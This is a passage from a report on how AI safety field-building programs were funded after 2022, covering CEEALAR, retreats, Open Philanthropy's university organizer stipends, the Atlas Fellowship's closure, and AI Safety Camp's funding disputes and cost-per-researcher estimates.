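Lightcone spent $7 million to $8 million renovating the new venue and lost about $1.5 million on operations before the campus established itself. Lightcone estimated that it was about $2.5 million worse off than if it had kept the offices for the same period, ignoring any rise in the property's value. *Lighthaven DC*, a 2026 study of whether to build a similar campus in Washington, described Lighthaven as a significant drain on Lightcone's finances in 2023 and 2024 but no longer one by 2026, even though some organizers still paid a reduced price or nothing.

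### CEEALAR in Blackpool

The Centre for Enabling EA Learning and Research (CEEALAR), formerly the EA Hotel, gives people free or subsidized room and board in Blackpool while they study or start projects. It suits people whose track records are too short to win a personal grant, and who may need a year of food and housing more than a salary.

CEEALAR ran short of money in 2023 when SFF, its largest donor, turned down its application, leaving it with less than four months of funds. *CEEALAR is funding constrained* (2023) appealed for £25,000, which CEEALAR's founder, Greg Colbourn, promised to match. The combined £50,000 would keep CEEALAR open until the end of May 2024, long enough to apply for another round of grants. That implies it needed at most about £25,000 a month, a fraction of what the Lightcone Offices cost, although it provided bedrooms as well as desks.

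Colbourn said he wanted the match partly as proof that other people thought CEEALAR worth funding. He would probably pay to keep it open until May even if donors didn't claim the full match, but was less sure he would if hardly anyone else gave. CEEALAR missed its target. It was still open in January 2024 but had little money left.

The shortage came after a busy 2023, when CEEALAR had 60 residents, more than in any of the previous three years. Over 95 percent of recent applicants worked on global catastrophic risks. One resident moved from running a filmmaking business to managing an AI safety field-building organization. Two others launched ML4Good UK, which offers training camps in machine learning and AI safety and planned to hold its first at CEEALAR in 2024. In a survey of former residents, 80 percent of those who replied were working in EA, mostly on AI safety. People who had left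 the field were probably less likely to reply, and some of those working in it would have entered it without staying at CEEALAR in Blackpool.

Someone who had been involved with CEEALAR for several years said that its staff and trustees spent a large share of their time looking for money. A funding shortage can therefore take a lot of time away from a small residence's other work, even if the residence never closes.

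### Retreats

Retreats bring a small group together for a few days, usually under one roof. CEA compared its own retreats with EAGx conferences and found them about as valuable per person but nearly twice as expensive, which made them an obvious cut when money was short. Some national EA groups reported running retreats far more cheaply, though, so the high cost was avoidable. Local groups can use plain accommodation and presumably pay for fewer flights.

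The venue can make a large difference to a retreat's cost. Lightcone's announcement, *The Lighthaven Campus is open for bookings*, listed prices of roughly $100 to $250 per person per day, with lower prices for projects Lightcone thought were good for the world. At those rates, three days would cost $300 to $750 per person before travel, compared with a total of about $845 per person at an EAGx in 2023. CEEALAR offered a much more modest setting and hosted a retreat for the whole team of ALLFED, a nonprofit that studies how to feed people after a global catastrophe.

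Organizers also lost some free help. In 2022 Lightcone had paid for many of the operations staff at the Icecone retreat, and for half of a machine learning bootcamp it ran with Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. Pace had spent weeks fitting out the extra floor for MATS without charging for his time. After 2023 Lightcone said it would rely much more on prices, so organizers who had borrowed its space and staff would now usually have to pay for them.

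Pace still thought short events were a good way to find people worth supporting. MATS trainees had spent about two and a half months in the offices, and he would have preferred to meet more candidates at a four-day workshop first, then invest in fewer of them. On that view, a retreat can be worth the money even at twice the price of a conference if it helps organizers avoid supporting the wrong people for months. Nobody seems to have tested whether four days is long enough to judge who is worth supporting.

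## Programs for university and school students in 2023

University groups, introductory courses and summer programs often reached people before they had chosen a career, while offices and retreats mostly served people who already had a strong interest in AI safety. Open Philanthropy kept paying university organizers throughout 2023. It ended stipends for undergraduates only after 2024, mainly because of how the payments looked on campus. But the Atlas Fellowship, a program for school students, closed in 2023, seven months after receiving a $2 million grant.

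### Paying for university groups

CEA funded EA university groups until 2022, when Open Philanthropy replaced CEA's program with its own University Group Organizer Fellowship. Organizers could request money for their own time, other organizers, and expenses such as posters, food and retreats. The fellowship also supported groups focused on longtermism, rationality or a single cause such as AI safety.

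By late 2024, Open Philanthropy typically paid undergraduate organizers in the US $21 to $27 an hour and other part-time organizers $25 to $32, somewhat less than it had advertised earlier. It generally paid each person a lump sum based partly on the hours they expected to work each week.

In 2022 Open Philanthropy also launched the Century Fellowship, which offered promising early-career people at least $100,000 a year for two years. Open Philanthropy hoped some would be exceptionally strong full-time group organizers. The 2022 cohort cost about $1.9 million, but not all the fellows ran groups.

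Open Philanthropy's spending on university organizers probably slowed in 2024, well after the funding shock. It had recommended about $5.87 million in grants by April 2024, or roughly $310,000 a month if the grants began in September 2022, the award date on its *University Organizer Fellowship* page. A year later, that page gave a total of $6.80 million for 2022 to 2024. The additional $925,000 comes to about $115,000 a month over the last eight months of 2024, although the later total may be missing some grants.

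The list of places that had received this money grew from 122 entries to 135 between the two updates, with a few duplicates in each. The list is cumulative, so a group that closed in 2023 would still be on it. Entries averaged about $50,000 each over more than two years, the size of a single Atlas scholarship in 2022.

CEA continued to support university groups in other ways. It mentored organizers, hosted retreats for them and ran an accelerator program for new groups. Ben West, CEA's interim head, wrote in November 2023 that it was supporting around 200 university groups. He also published CEA's budget for groups that year:

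| Part of CEA's groups program | 2023 budget |
|---|---|
| City, national and other non-university groups | $4.49M |
| University groups | $1.26M |
| Online courses | $0.91M |
| Shared costs | $0.22M |
| Total | $6.88M |

CEA was underspending its overall budget that year, so it probably spent less on groups than it had budgeted. The table still shows that most of its groups money went to city and national groups. Students depended much more on Open Philanthropy, which gave university organizers roughly three times as much per year as CEA had budgeted for university groups.

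### The organizer CEA could not afford

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) gives Community Building Grants to city and national groups, often to pay a professional organizer's salary. In late 2023 it wanted to fund an organizer in Boston for about $110,000, but had no room in its budget. Its *CEA is fundraising, and funding constrained* (2023) used the job as an example of what extra donations might fund. CEA did not promise that the next $110,000 would go to Boston, but the example gives a fair idea of what fell just below its funding bar.

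The sum was only 2.4 percent of CEA's budget for non-university groups, but it would have paid for 100 average travel grants to EA Global, or for about 14 to 17 undergraduates to organize for ten hours a week over a 30-week academic year. One salary was therefore hard to fit into the budget when CEA was already turning down cheaper requests. Boston may still have been a good use of money, since a full-time organizer can stay for years and students graduate.

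CEA's dependence on one large donor made this harder. Open Philanthropy tried to pay no more than what it considered its fair share of CEA's budget, 80 percent in 2023. A project could therefore seem worthwhile to both organizations and still go unfunded if nobody else paid. West also said that, to his knowledge, Open Philanthropy had never told CEA to stop a program for paying too little attention to catastrophic risks. But it had declined to fund some activities for that reason, and CEA then dropped them unless it found other money. He didn't say whether this had happened with Boston.

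West's basic argument for paying organizers was that someone who spent a year telling everyone they knew about EA could probably get at least one other person excited about it. If that person went on to do as much good as the organizer, the organizer would have doubled their lifetime impact with one year's work. West called this story overly simplistic. It assumes that the recruit would otherwise have done nothing comparable.

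Even one of CEA's chosen success stories suggests a smaller effect. A member of an AI safety team's technical staff estimated that his EA group had brought forward his involvement in longtermist work by two to six years, which is 5 to 15 percent of a 40-year career. That could still easily repay the cost of a student group, but it is far less than a whole additional career.

### EA groups and AI safety groups

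Until the end of 2024, general EA groups and AI safety groups at universities could apply to the same Open Philanthropy program. Open Philanthropy then directed the EA groups back to CEA and continued to fund the AI safety groups, which already received the vast majority of its funding for non-EA groups.

Open Philanthropy gave mostly administrative reasons. Its team was working in more areas than in 2022, and funding university groups well took a lot of attention. CEA already mentored the groups' organizers and met them at retreats, so it knew more about which groups were doing well. Good Ventures also wanted to focus on fewer strategies, although it had not decided to leave this area. Open Philanthropy said it thought as highly of student groups as before, and that they helped graduates move into jobs with altruistic impact.

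Open Philanthropy had paid for most of CEA's budget in 2023, and if that continued, much of the money for EA groups would still come from Open Philanthropy. The larger change was that EA groups now had to compete with conferences and city organizers for money within CEA's budget, while AI safety groups had a funder to themselves.

AI safety groups were also getting more specialized support. In October 2024 Open Philanthropy gave $886,285 to Kairos, which advises and trains the people who run them, according to Longterm Wiki's *Kairos Project*. The grant covered mentorship, workshops and residencies. Kairos later took over funding the groups through its Pathfinder Fellowship and said it would give them about as much as Open Philanthropy would have. Groups without a legal entity would get a card with a spending limit instead of money in an organizer's bank account, which Kairos expected to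 simplify taxes and record-keeping.

Funding for a summer research program for students at the University of Chicago grew over the same years. Open Philanthropy gave the university's Existential Risk Laboratory $285,000 in May 2023 and $301,800 in April 2024, according to two Longterm Wiki entries. Good Ventures' *University of Chicago* lists two grants totaling $380,800 in 2025, a third more than in 2023. The program supports research on AI and other existential risks.

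The evidence is less clear for individual universities. Harvard and Stanford were on Open Philanthropy's list of funded places by April 2024, while MIT and the Oxford AI Society appeared only on the later list. The list usually gives only the university's name, so a grant to Harvard could have paid for an EA group, an AI safety group or both. MIT students could still have had a group before the university was listed, either run by volunteers or funded by other sources.

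Support for AI safety students almost certainly grew between 2023 and 2025. It is much less certain that general EA groups shrank at the same time. Open Philanthropy was still funding EA groups through 2024, and CEA was supporting about 200 university groups in late 2023, but neither fact shows how many groups were active before the FTX collapse. There is better evidence of tighter funding for city groups, since Berlin lost the money for its organizer and Boston never got any.

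### The end of undergraduate stipends

After 2024 Open Philanthropy also stopped offering stipends to new undergraduate applicants, including those who ran AI safety groups. It continued to fund group expenses, graduate student organizers and full-time organizers who were not students. The original announcement omitted graduate students by mistake, which Open Philanthropy corrected in January 2025. People who had applied before the deadline would generally keep their stipends until the end of that academic year.

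Open Philanthropy called this a difficult decision. In its surveys, organizers said stipends had made them more motivated and effective and that they spent more hours on their groups. A few said they could not have organized without the money. The average effect was substantial but "not enormous".

But organizers also reported that other students often had a mildly or moderately negative view of the payments, and some organizers were reluctant to mention them. Undergraduates in other kinds of student group are rarely paid for part-time organizing. Open Philanthropy thought that people who were already explaining unusual ideas about altruism or AI shouldn't also have to justify being paid.

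Lightcone's Oliver Habryka thought dropping the stipends was a mistake. He argued that if they were among the best uses of the money, dropping them to look frugal was wasteful, because someone would have to spend more elsewhere to do the same amount of good. He also thought it would put organizers in the strange position of telling newcomers about cost-effectiveness while admitting that their funder had turned down a cost-effective grant because people found it odd.

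One reader called this circular, because Open Philanthropy evidently believed the change would do more good once it counted the effect on reputation, and so wasn't giving up its principles. Another pointed out that a paid organizer can do more work than a volunteer without being worth the extra cost, because an organizer's main job is to interest other students in altruism, and paying the organizer may put those students off.

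I find that reply stronger than Habryka's objection, because the surveys measured organizers' effort and not how many students they recruited.

A third reader argued that ending the stipends gives an advantage to students whose families can support them, since running a group helps students get jobs in EA. This reader suggested paying only organizers with financial need, at no more than the usual campus wage. That would have addressed much of the concern about appearances and kept some of the people who couldn't organize unpaid. Open Philanthropy's announcement didn't discuss this option.

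### Introductory courses

University groups often introduce newcomers through a course of readings and weekly discussions. People without a group nearby can take a course like this online. CEA budgeted about $907,000 for its online courses in 2023, nearly three-quarters as much as it budgeted for university groups.

These courses introduce EA as a whole, but some participants go on to AI safety. One person began CEA's introductory course unconvinced, but by the end had given notice at work to look for an AI safety job, and later became a software engineer at an AI safety organization. CEA chose this case, like that of the man whose EA group sped up his career, to show what its programs could do, and presumably few participants resign because of the course.

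In AI Safety Fundamentals, a course run by the nonprofit BlueDot Impact, participants read about AI alignment or governance and discuss the material in small online groups. BlueDot also publishes its readings, so students can run a similar course on their own campus. The main thing they need is a facilitator's time, which the undergraduate stipends had been paying for. A group that lost its stipends but kept its expenses budget could still buy food for a reading group, but its facilitator would have to work unpaid.

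### The Atlas Fellowship

The Atlas Fellowship looked for exceptional students before they reached university. It offered 13- to 19-year-olds from any country a scholarship and a free 11-day program on subjects such as AI, reasoning and personal growth. Applicants answered puzzles and unusual questions, such as whether aliens would be more likely to enjoy human food or human music. Fellows also got help with college applications and could apply for money to start their own projects.

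Open Philanthropy gave Atlas $5 million through CEA in March 2022. The Future Fund provided another $5 million, according to EA Forum's *Atlas Fellowship*. Atlas ran five programs that year, four in Berkeley and one in the UK, each with 8 to 31 students. Impala's *Atlas Fellowship Inc*, which uses Atlas's tax filings, lists a total of 106 students. Atlas counted 111 fellows from 18 countries, perhaps because a few won a place but didn't attend.

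The 2022 Atlas scholarship was worth $50,000. In February 2023 a rejected applicant asked on the EA Forum why high-school students needed so much, and estimated the full cost at $80,000 to $90,000 per fellow. Atlas's 2022 expenses were slightly below that estimate, at $8.11 million, or about $76,500 for each of the 106 students, though this includes the organization's setup costs and smaller prizes for finalists.

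The applicant noted that older summer programs attracted talented students without offering a large scholarship. A defender replied that $50,000 would let a young person do early research instead of dull paid work. But fellows could spend the money only on academic or professional development, so it might not have covered their rent while they did research. One fellow said that many of them had spent very little of it in the first year.

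Atlas became cheaper in 2023. It cut the scholarship to $10,000, planned two summer sessions for up to 100 fellows, and gave the program a special focus on AI. It also considered holding sessions in November and December if enough strong students applied. The figures collected by Siviq, a site that publishes data from nonprofits' tax filings, show how quickly its income fell:

| Year | Contributions received | Expenses |
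|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $8.43M | $8.11M |
| 2023 | $4.45M | $4.46M |
| 2024 | $0.30M | $0.83M |

### Why Atlas closed

In November 2023 Atlas announced that it would run no more programs. One of its co-founders gave three reasons in Atlas Fellowship's *November 2023 Update* (2023). He had hoped to expand to hundreds of students a year, but funders now seemed unlikely to support that. The program had helped its students, though less than he had hoped. He and other staff also thought they could do more good by working directly on AI safety, since AI was advancing quickly.

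Open Philanthropy kept funding Atlas after the FTX collapse, although the funding reason sounds like a consequence of that collapse. Good Ventures' *Atlas Fellowship* lists a grant of $1.8 million in December 2022, during Open Philanthropy's pause. Good Ventures lists another $2 million in April 2023, after Open Philanthropy had raised its funding bar. Atlas may have counted as an existing commitment in December, but by April Open Philanthropy evidently still thought the program was worth supporting at some size.

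Atlas also doesn't seem to have lost much of the money it had expected from the Future Fund. The four grants added up to $13.8 million, and Atlas reported $13.2 million in contributions from 2022 to 2024. This comparison is only a rough check, because the yearly figures don't match the grant dates and other donors may have filled a gap. But it makes a sudden loss of FTX money an unlikely explanation for the closure.

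Atlas lacked the money to grow. If it filled all 100 places in 2023, each place cost about $45,000, even with the smaller scholarship. At that rate, 300 students would have cost more than $13 million a year, about as much as Atlas received in total. Open Philanthropy's $2 million grant would have paid for fewer than 50 students.

Atlas also had little money left for another summer program of the same size. At the end of 2023 it held $2.9 million in cash and expected another $0.9 million in pledges, but it owed $3.1 million in grants, mostly scholarships that fellows had yet to claim. Its net assets were about $800,000, less than a fifth of what it had spent that year. Running again in 2024 would have required a new grant, and the co-founder didn't say whether he had asked for one.

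Money was therefore one cause among several. The founder was disappointed with the results and wanted to do something else, so a smaller Atlas probably had little appeal. If he had thought the program was doing extremely well, he might have kept it at 100 students and tried to raise another few million dollars. His disappointment is the best available evidence about the program's impact, since he had good reason to present it favorably, but he published no figures.

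Atlas was still closing in 2024, when it spent $580,000 on premises, recovered $261,000 in rent, and kept paying scholarships to former fellows. At the end of the year, it owed $1.6 million in grants and had $2.2 million in cash to cover them.

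## Research training programs from mid-2023

The Atlas Fellowship had enough cash to wind down in an orderly way. AI Safety Camp (AISC) ran out of money for its staff in the same year and kept going without paying them. AISC is a part-time program in which newcomers work in small teams for about three months, each team on one research project. In its first five years it ran eight editions, with 74 teams and 251 participants.

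### An edition without salaries

Some of AISC's grants had come from FTX money. After FTX collapsed, AISC set aside $255,000 in case the bankruptcy estate demanded that money back. In early 2023 it sent Open Philanthropy a brief application to replace the FTX funds, and Open Philanthropy turned it down. In June 2023 AISC froze a year's salary for three staff, and its operations coordinator had to leave. Linda Linsefors, who had started the camp, and Remmelt Ellen, who had helped build it, decided to run a ninth edition as volunteers.

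AI Safety Camp (AISC) described its funding situation in a December 2023 fundraiser. Its budgets assumed pay of $7,000 a month per organizer, or $252,000 a year for three people. The frozen FTX money was therefore probably much of the money meant for the frozen salaries. If so, the mere risk of a claim by the FTX estate was enough to stop the salaries. AISC also had $99,000 left from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), but only for participants' stipends.

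In January 2024, AI Safety Camp (AISC) published an appeal called *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*. It said that 130 people had joined the ninth edition, across 26 projects, and that the organizers had no savings left to run another. *AISC9 has ended and there will be an AISC10* later gave a final count of 159 participants, the most of any edition, and two staff, the fewest. The organizers also used 150 as a round number. The figure of 130 probably leaves out project leads, since AISC had advertised 29 projects, and 130 team members plus 29 leads makes 159.

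The camp's eighth edition had at least 66 people, counting team leads, so the ninth was a bit more than twice as large. One critic of the appeal counted 52 participants in the eighth edition, which would mean that the camp had tripled in a year. That count looks too low, because twelve of the edition's fourteen teams had 52 members between them, not counting leads.

AISC received about as many applications to join teams for 2024 (222) as for 2023 (219), so it grew by accepting more than half of the applicants instead of roughly a quarter.

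### How two volunteers ran it

The organizers could do this because they had handed much of the work to "research leads". In September 2023 AI Safety Camp invited anyone with a project idea and some research experience to apply to lead a team. The organizers helped applicants turn their ideas into plans, then advertised the plans they accepted. Each lead wrote questions for the people applying to join their project, interviewed them and picked the team.

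Organizers had previously spent more time reading applications from prospective team members than on anything else. Reviewers often couldn't tell whether an applicant suited a project that needed particular skills, while leads usually knew whom they wanted to work with for three months. The format also didn't depend on established researchers, who have little time to spare. Because everything happened online, AISC didn't pay for venues or flights. The organizers' main remaining job, giving individual feedback on every proposal, became the new bottleneck.

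The edition still suffered from the lack of staff. Two people can offer roughly what AISC described for a minimal budget. They get the projects started, but give teams no continuous support afterwards and have no time to evaluate or improve the program. The volunteers also had less time to choose projects. They rejected a third of the proposals for restricting AI development and a fifth of the rest, and said they would have liked to question the leads more closely about their plans.

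Relying on leads is also risky. In the 2023 edition, the lead of an eleven-member team fell ill at the start and often had other commitments. The members split the work into six smaller projects on new ways of using language models, and produced several tools and posts. They coped well, but a less confident team of newcomers might have stopped working together, and with no staff to support the teams, nobody would notice.

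The ninth edition worked for some participants. One, a recent law graduate, joined a project on how AI developers could disclose the copyrighted material in their training data, as the EU's AI Act requires. The team sent its proposal to the EU's AI Office, and the graduate later took a job in Brussels with the Center for Democracy and Technology, a policy nonprofit.

### Why funders said no

Lightcone's Oliver Habryka evaluated the camp for the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF). He felt good about the LTFF's grants to earlier editions, but he was unexcited by nearly all the research directions and leads for what he recalled as the 2023 edition, and he thought the leads were much worse than in previous years. He gave this more weight than the camp's past record because the new format depended heavily on the leads. He considered funding only the teams he liked, but found too few and recommended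 against a grant.

The organizers reported a similar answer for the ninth edition. The person who had last evaluated them for both SFF and the LTFF, presumably Habryka, was too busy to do it again. He guessed he wouldn't be very interested in most of the projects, or in the stream about restricting AI development. If one person's judgment decided whether both funds supported AISC, it had even fewer independent sources of money than a list of its funders would suggest.

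Linsefors pointed out that this was one opinion, and that people in AI safety are often unexcited by most of the rest of the field's work. She noted that Habryka had turned against AISC as AI safety funding dropped sharply. She also expected much disagreement about which projects were useless. AISC accepts any project with a reasonable plan, a believable account of how it would help, and no large downside. She thought this openness produced both the few projects Habryka likes and the many he doesn't.

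The history of one 2023 project supports her view. Its team drafted text for the technical standards that accompany the EU's AI Act, and the work grew into an organization called AI Standards Lab. According to Ellen's *11th edition of AI Safety Camp*, the project later received $594,000 in grants, including $184,000 from SFF and $200,000 from Open Philanthropy. That is more than 40 percent of the $1.4 million that projects from all editions had raised by early 2025. Habryka may well have liked this project at the time. But a funder who rejects a whole edition because most of its projects look weak also rejects the occasional project that other funders will want to support.

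Another $305,000 of the $1.4 million apparently went to a project that Ellen himself leads, on whether advanced AI can be controlled at all. The total is therefore weaker evidence of what newcomers achieve than it first seems.

Open Philanthropy's reasons are harder to establish. One former participant suggested that Open Philanthropy couldn't be seen to fund Ellen because of his public positions. The head of its capacity-building team replied that the AISC leaders' involvement in Stop AI protests had not been a factor, and that taking part in protests was unlikely, on its own, to count for much in decisions about training programs. The team head did not give the reasons in that reply.

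The organizers' own explanation was that AISC didn't fit Open Philanthropy's grant programs, which supported university courses, individuals early in their careers, and programs that selected "highly talented" young people. They had also heard that another organization had to choose research topics Open Philanthropy's staff liked, and were unwilling to do the same. Ellen added that he had criticized Open Philanthropy online for supporting AI companies, in a way that was "quite in your face". The statement about protests neither rules out nor supports the possibility that this criticism played a part.

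Linsefors later agreed that Ellen's image was getting in the way of funding. She also said that there would be no AISC without him, and that embarrassed donors could give anonymously.

Fundraising was also harder because donors couldn't fund only technical research or only advocacy. Ellen resisted separate fundraising because he didn't want the camp to split into factions, or one organizer to earn more than the other. AI Safety Camp eventually let donors who gave at least $5,000 to its eleventh edition choose an area. Two donors then gave $15,000 for the projects on stopping or pausing AI, which had put other people off.

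The salaries therefore stopped in 2023 because money was short, but a judgment about merit is part of the reason no large funder restored them.

### Open or selective training

Much of the argument over the January 2024 appeal was about MATS, which accepts far fewer people than AISC and pairs them with established researchers. The critic who had counted 52 participants thought there was a more than 30 percent chance that funders had a good reason for declining to fund AISC. He thought MATS had steadily improved over two years and was now more prestigious than AISC. Because the best newcomers could also join a program called Astra or go directly to residencies at AI companies, he expected AISC to get weaker applicants and senior researchers to waste their time mentoring them.

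He found little recent research to weigh against this. All but two of the papers AISC listed were from 2021 or earlier. One of those two appeared in what he called a second-tier journal, and the other at a workshop. He also argued that the number of new researchers was the wrong measure, because a few people produce most of the valuable research.

Linsefors agreed that AISC's participants were less talented on average, and she recommended MATS to anyone who could get in. But she thought that after MATS had taken the top applicants and mentors, there were still hundreds of people worth mentoring and dozens able to mentor them. She said that believing only programs like MATS are worth running requires believing both that only the top talent matters and that MATS never rejects anyone worth accepting. She was unsure about the first claim and thought the second was absurd. Some AISC participants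 later get into MATS, which suggests that its selectors miss people, or at least that people improve enough after AISC to be accepted.

She also rejected the point about mentors' time. A research lead proposes a project and does a good part of the work, and in return gets help from several other people. That is easier than general mentoring, and less experienced people can do it. She said most of AISC's value came from what participants learned and did afterwards, so it made little sense to judge the camp by papers from a three-month project.

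Cost is the strongest argument for the open model. A 2021–22 participant who had also attended MATS thought that MATS did more good overall, but guessed that AISC was about 50 times cheaper. An AISC organizer put the camp's cost at $600 to $3,000 per participant and guessed that MATS cost about $50,000, including stipends. By those figures, one place at MATS costs as much as 17 to 83 places at AISC. The MATS figure is an outsider's guess, but AISC would still be far cheaper if the true cost were half that.

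Whether MATS or a cheaper program is better value depends on how well programs can identify future researchers in advance. If a few people do most of the important work and MATS can recognize nearly all of them, it may be worth its price. If many future researchers look ordinary at 22, or can't leave a job for a full-time program in California, a cheap program with a low admission bar will find people MATS would miss.

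Lucius Bushnaq, now a researcher at the AI safety organization Apollo Research, said that the 2022 edition of AI Safety Camp (AISC) had brought him into the field. Both of Apollo's co-founders and four of its other employees were AISC alumni. Bushnaq gave AISC €5,000 when he learned that it was short of money.

But he also recalled that established mentors had proposed the projects in his edition. The later camps mostly run without such mentors, so Habryka gave the old successes less weight. Bushnaq had looked briefly at the ninth edition's projects and thought they seemed no worse on average than those in his own. Habryka had also looked at the newer projects and disagreed about their quality. In early 2024 it was too soon to judge the projects by participants' careers.

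Another worry was that an open program might do harm. A 2021 participant thought the advocacy projects could make people in AI safety seem careless or uninformed, and that newcomers might not realize how unusual some of the organizers' views were. This person still expected AISC to do more good than harm. Ellen replied that he had scoped the projects carefully. For example, the project on messages to Congress would assess possible campaigns but not carry them out.

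### What a new researcher costs

AISC had hired Arb Research, a consultancy, to find out how many researchers the camp produced. The firm's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* concluded that 5 to 10 percent of participants become AI safety researchers and would not otherwise have joined the field, at a cost of roughly $12,000 to $30,000 per new researcher.

Arb surveyed participants from every edition and received responses from 24, about a tenth of them. It also looked up the careers of 101 people from the fourth to sixth editions, which were all held online. Of these, 21 first published on AI or AI safety after the camp, not counting their camp project or work that followed from it. Arb then removed people who already had research experience in AI or a related field, which left eight people, or 7.9 percent of the 101, who had plausibly changed direction after the camp.

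In the survey, four of the 24 respondents (17 percent) said that AISC had been pivotal in their starting alignment research. Another eight said it had encouraged them in a direction they were already going. People with strong feelings are more likely to answer surveys, so Arb also calculated a lower bound. If AISC had been pivotal for none of the people who didn't reply, the rate would be four in 249, or 1.6 percent. Arb preferred the estimate from career records, which was 5 to 10 percent, and was about 70 percent confident in that range.

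That range is somewhat too narrow. With only eight cases among 101 people, chance alone makes anything from about 4 to 15 percent plausible. More seriously, a publication list doesn't show why a person published. Most AISC applicants are already interested in AI safety, so some of the eight might have started publishing anyway.

To get the cost, Arb divided AISC's proposed yearly budgets by the number of new researchers it expected from 100 participants:

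| Yearly budget | If 5% become researchers | If 10% do |
|---|---|---|
| $60,000 | $12,000 each | $6,000 each |
| $300,000 | $60,000 each | $30,000 each |

The headline range pairs the low budget with the low conversion rate and the high budget with the high rate. This assumes that a better-funded camp converts more people, which is reasonable, but Arb had no evidence for it. Without that assumption, the full range is $6,000 to $60,000.

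The tenth edition, which cost $189,000, allows a check of the estimate against real spending. If it had as many participants as the ninth, Arb's conversion rates would give about 8 to 16 new researchers at $12,000 to $24,000 each, which closely matches the headline range. At the survey's minimum conversion rate of 1.6 percent, however, each new researcher would have cost about $74,000. Both calculations apply conversion rates from older camps to a format with less experienced leads.

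For comparison, Arb estimated from the LTFF's grants that training one person for a year cost $53,000 and supporting a researcher for a year cost about $80,000. It tentatively concluded that creating a new researcher through AISC was slightly better than funding a typical AI safety project. It stressed that this depended on whether the field was short of researchers or money, since training more people does little good if nobody can pay them afterwards. This caveat matters a lot because by 2023 funders were telling applicants that money was short.

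Arb Research also compared its result with an estimate for the ML Safety Scholars course. If each new researcher costs $30,000 and does the equivalent of ten years of good research, AISC would produce about 333 such years per $1 million, which Arb considered close to the figure for the course. The ten-year figure is an assumption, so the match isn't strong evidence for either program.

Arb was not fully independent of AISC. The organizers paid for the study, and one of its two authors had taken part in early camps. Arb's co-founder Gavin Leech is also an alumnus, and the report names him as a typical researcher produced by AISC. Leech did not work on the study, and Ellen said that the main evaluator, Sam Holton, had no connection with the camp. Holton had expected to find hardly anyone whose path had really changed, and was surprised by how many there were. Ellen himself advised readers to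 treat the report with some caution.

Linsefors had asked Arb to interview the most successful alumni about how much AISC had mattered to them, and the results were to appear in a second report. The interviews would help address the critic's point about outstanding researchers. The first report does not settle that point because it counts new researchers but does not measure the quality of their work.

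### AISC since 2024

The appeal worked. Many small donors gave through Manifund, a site for funding charitable projects, and later in 2024 the organizers found enough money for back pay and for salaries for a tenth edition. The volunteers of the ninth edition therefore seem to have eventually received some pay, though they couldn't count on it when they did the work.

| Edition | Ran | Projects | Money |
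|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2023 | 14 | Organizers' pay frozen in June |
| 9 | January–April 2024 | 26 | $99,000 for stipends, none for salaries |
| 10 | January–April 2025 | 32 | $189,000 spent |
| 11 | January–April 2026 | 29 | $45,000 raised on Manifund, plus matched gifts |

Applications for the tenth edition rose by 65 percent to 405. AISC spent $110,000 on three organizers, $76,000 on stipends and about $3,000 on everything else. In early 2025 Ellen listed $103,000 raised over the previous twelve months, including $30,000 from SFF's smaller, faster grants. The rest of the roughly $189,000 spent must have come from elsewhere, possibly from funds AISC had held back after FTX's collapse.

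AISC could no longer offer a stipend to everyone who wanted one. It paid research leads $1,500 and gave $1,000 to 42 team members from low-income countries, but turned down 81 other requests. One former participant thought it should drop stipends, because SPAR, another part-time research program, filled its places without them. A research lead from a recent edition said the stipend had eased his worries about money and let him concentrate on the project. Both could be right, since a program can fill its places without stipends and still get less working time from participants who need the money.

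AI Safety Camp (2025) reported that projects from its tenth edition had led to published papers and grants for further research, and helped some members move to full-time work in AI safety.

Raising money for the eleventh edition was harder. In January 2025 the organizers posted another appeal, titled *We don't want to post again "This might be the last AI Safety Camp"*. LessWrong's *AI Safety Camp* lists it at 36 points, compared with 198 for the original appeal a year earlier. Donors gave $45,115 toward a goal of $300,000, just enough for the plan to host 25 projects with two organizers paid $30,500 each. That was a little over four months' pay at the rate AISC had budgeted in 2023.

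Linsefors left at this point. She said she was tired of organizing and wanted to do other things, and that nothing was wrong with AISC. She said this was normal for her after running the same event a few times. Robert Kralisch, who had led a team in the 2023 edition, took over the research projects. While preparing the eleventh edition, AISC said it would start recruiting a third organizer if donors gave more than $40,000 for future salaries.

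SFF had become more supportive by then and offered to match up to $110,000 in donations. Feedback from SFF's side on an earlier application had included strong praise and an explanation that about 100 projects were competing for SFF's money and that funding had tightened after Open Philanthropy stopped supporting the rationalist community.

AI Safety Camp's eleventh edition ran online from January to April 2026, according to the camp's announcement. Kralisch accepted 19 of 31 research proposals (61 percent), down from about 80 percent of the equivalent proposals in the ninth edition. Ellen doubled the number of projects on stopping or pausing AI to ten.

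In January 2026, Ellen posted *12th Edition of AI Safety Camp* on Manifund, asking for at least $20,000 and ideally $90,000. With 41 days left, nobody had pledged anything on the site. SFF was still prepared to match $90,000. A later version of the appeal gave the remaining match as $50,000, which suggests that donors had used $40,000 of it. With SFF's contribution, those donations would total about $80,000 toward a basic budget of $126,000. If AISC keeps to its usual calendar, the twelfth edition would begin in January 2027.

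### Other ways to train

When AISC began, most people its organizers asked said that AI safety didn't need training programs. By 2025 Ellen was telling donors that there were now many such programs, and that the field had a greater need for salaries and for people to manage organizations. He now argued for keeping AISC alive partly on the grounds that an existing program could expand quickly if governments and companies began spending much more on AI safety, and that rebuilding one from scratch would cost more than maintaining it.

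MATS was among the programs that lasted, and by the summer of 2025 it had reached its eighth numbered program, MATS 8.0. MATS (2025) lists projects from that summer that go well beyond making models behave safely. For example, one trainee in the security track studied how AI companies could prove that they comply with laws and international agreements.

Other programs served people who fell between AISC's participants and those of MATS. Established researchers usually lead the projects at SPAR, which doesn't pay participants but gives teams several thousand dollars in computing credit if they need it. One AISC research lead thought he would have been too inexperienced to lead a project at SPAR. AISC gave him a chance because its organizers judged mainly his idea. Two members of his team later made AI safety their main focus.

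ARENA, which teaches the technical skills for AI safety research, is hard to get into but publishes its whole curriculum online. A former AISC participant suggested that applicants the camp rejected could lead or join small study groups using courses like this. The groups would cost little and give these applicants an alternative to waiting for the next round. But someone would have to organize them, and AISC had been short of organizers since 2023.

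## Grants, mentors and jobs after training

Trainees who finish AISC, ARENA or MATS often have an unfinished project and no income, though they may have a mentor willing to keep advising them. Some find jobs straight away, but others need a personal grant, usually for six months or a year, to produce enough work to interest an employer. The LTFF made more of these small grants than any other EA-linked funder it knew of, but from May 2023 it made over a third fewer per month than before.

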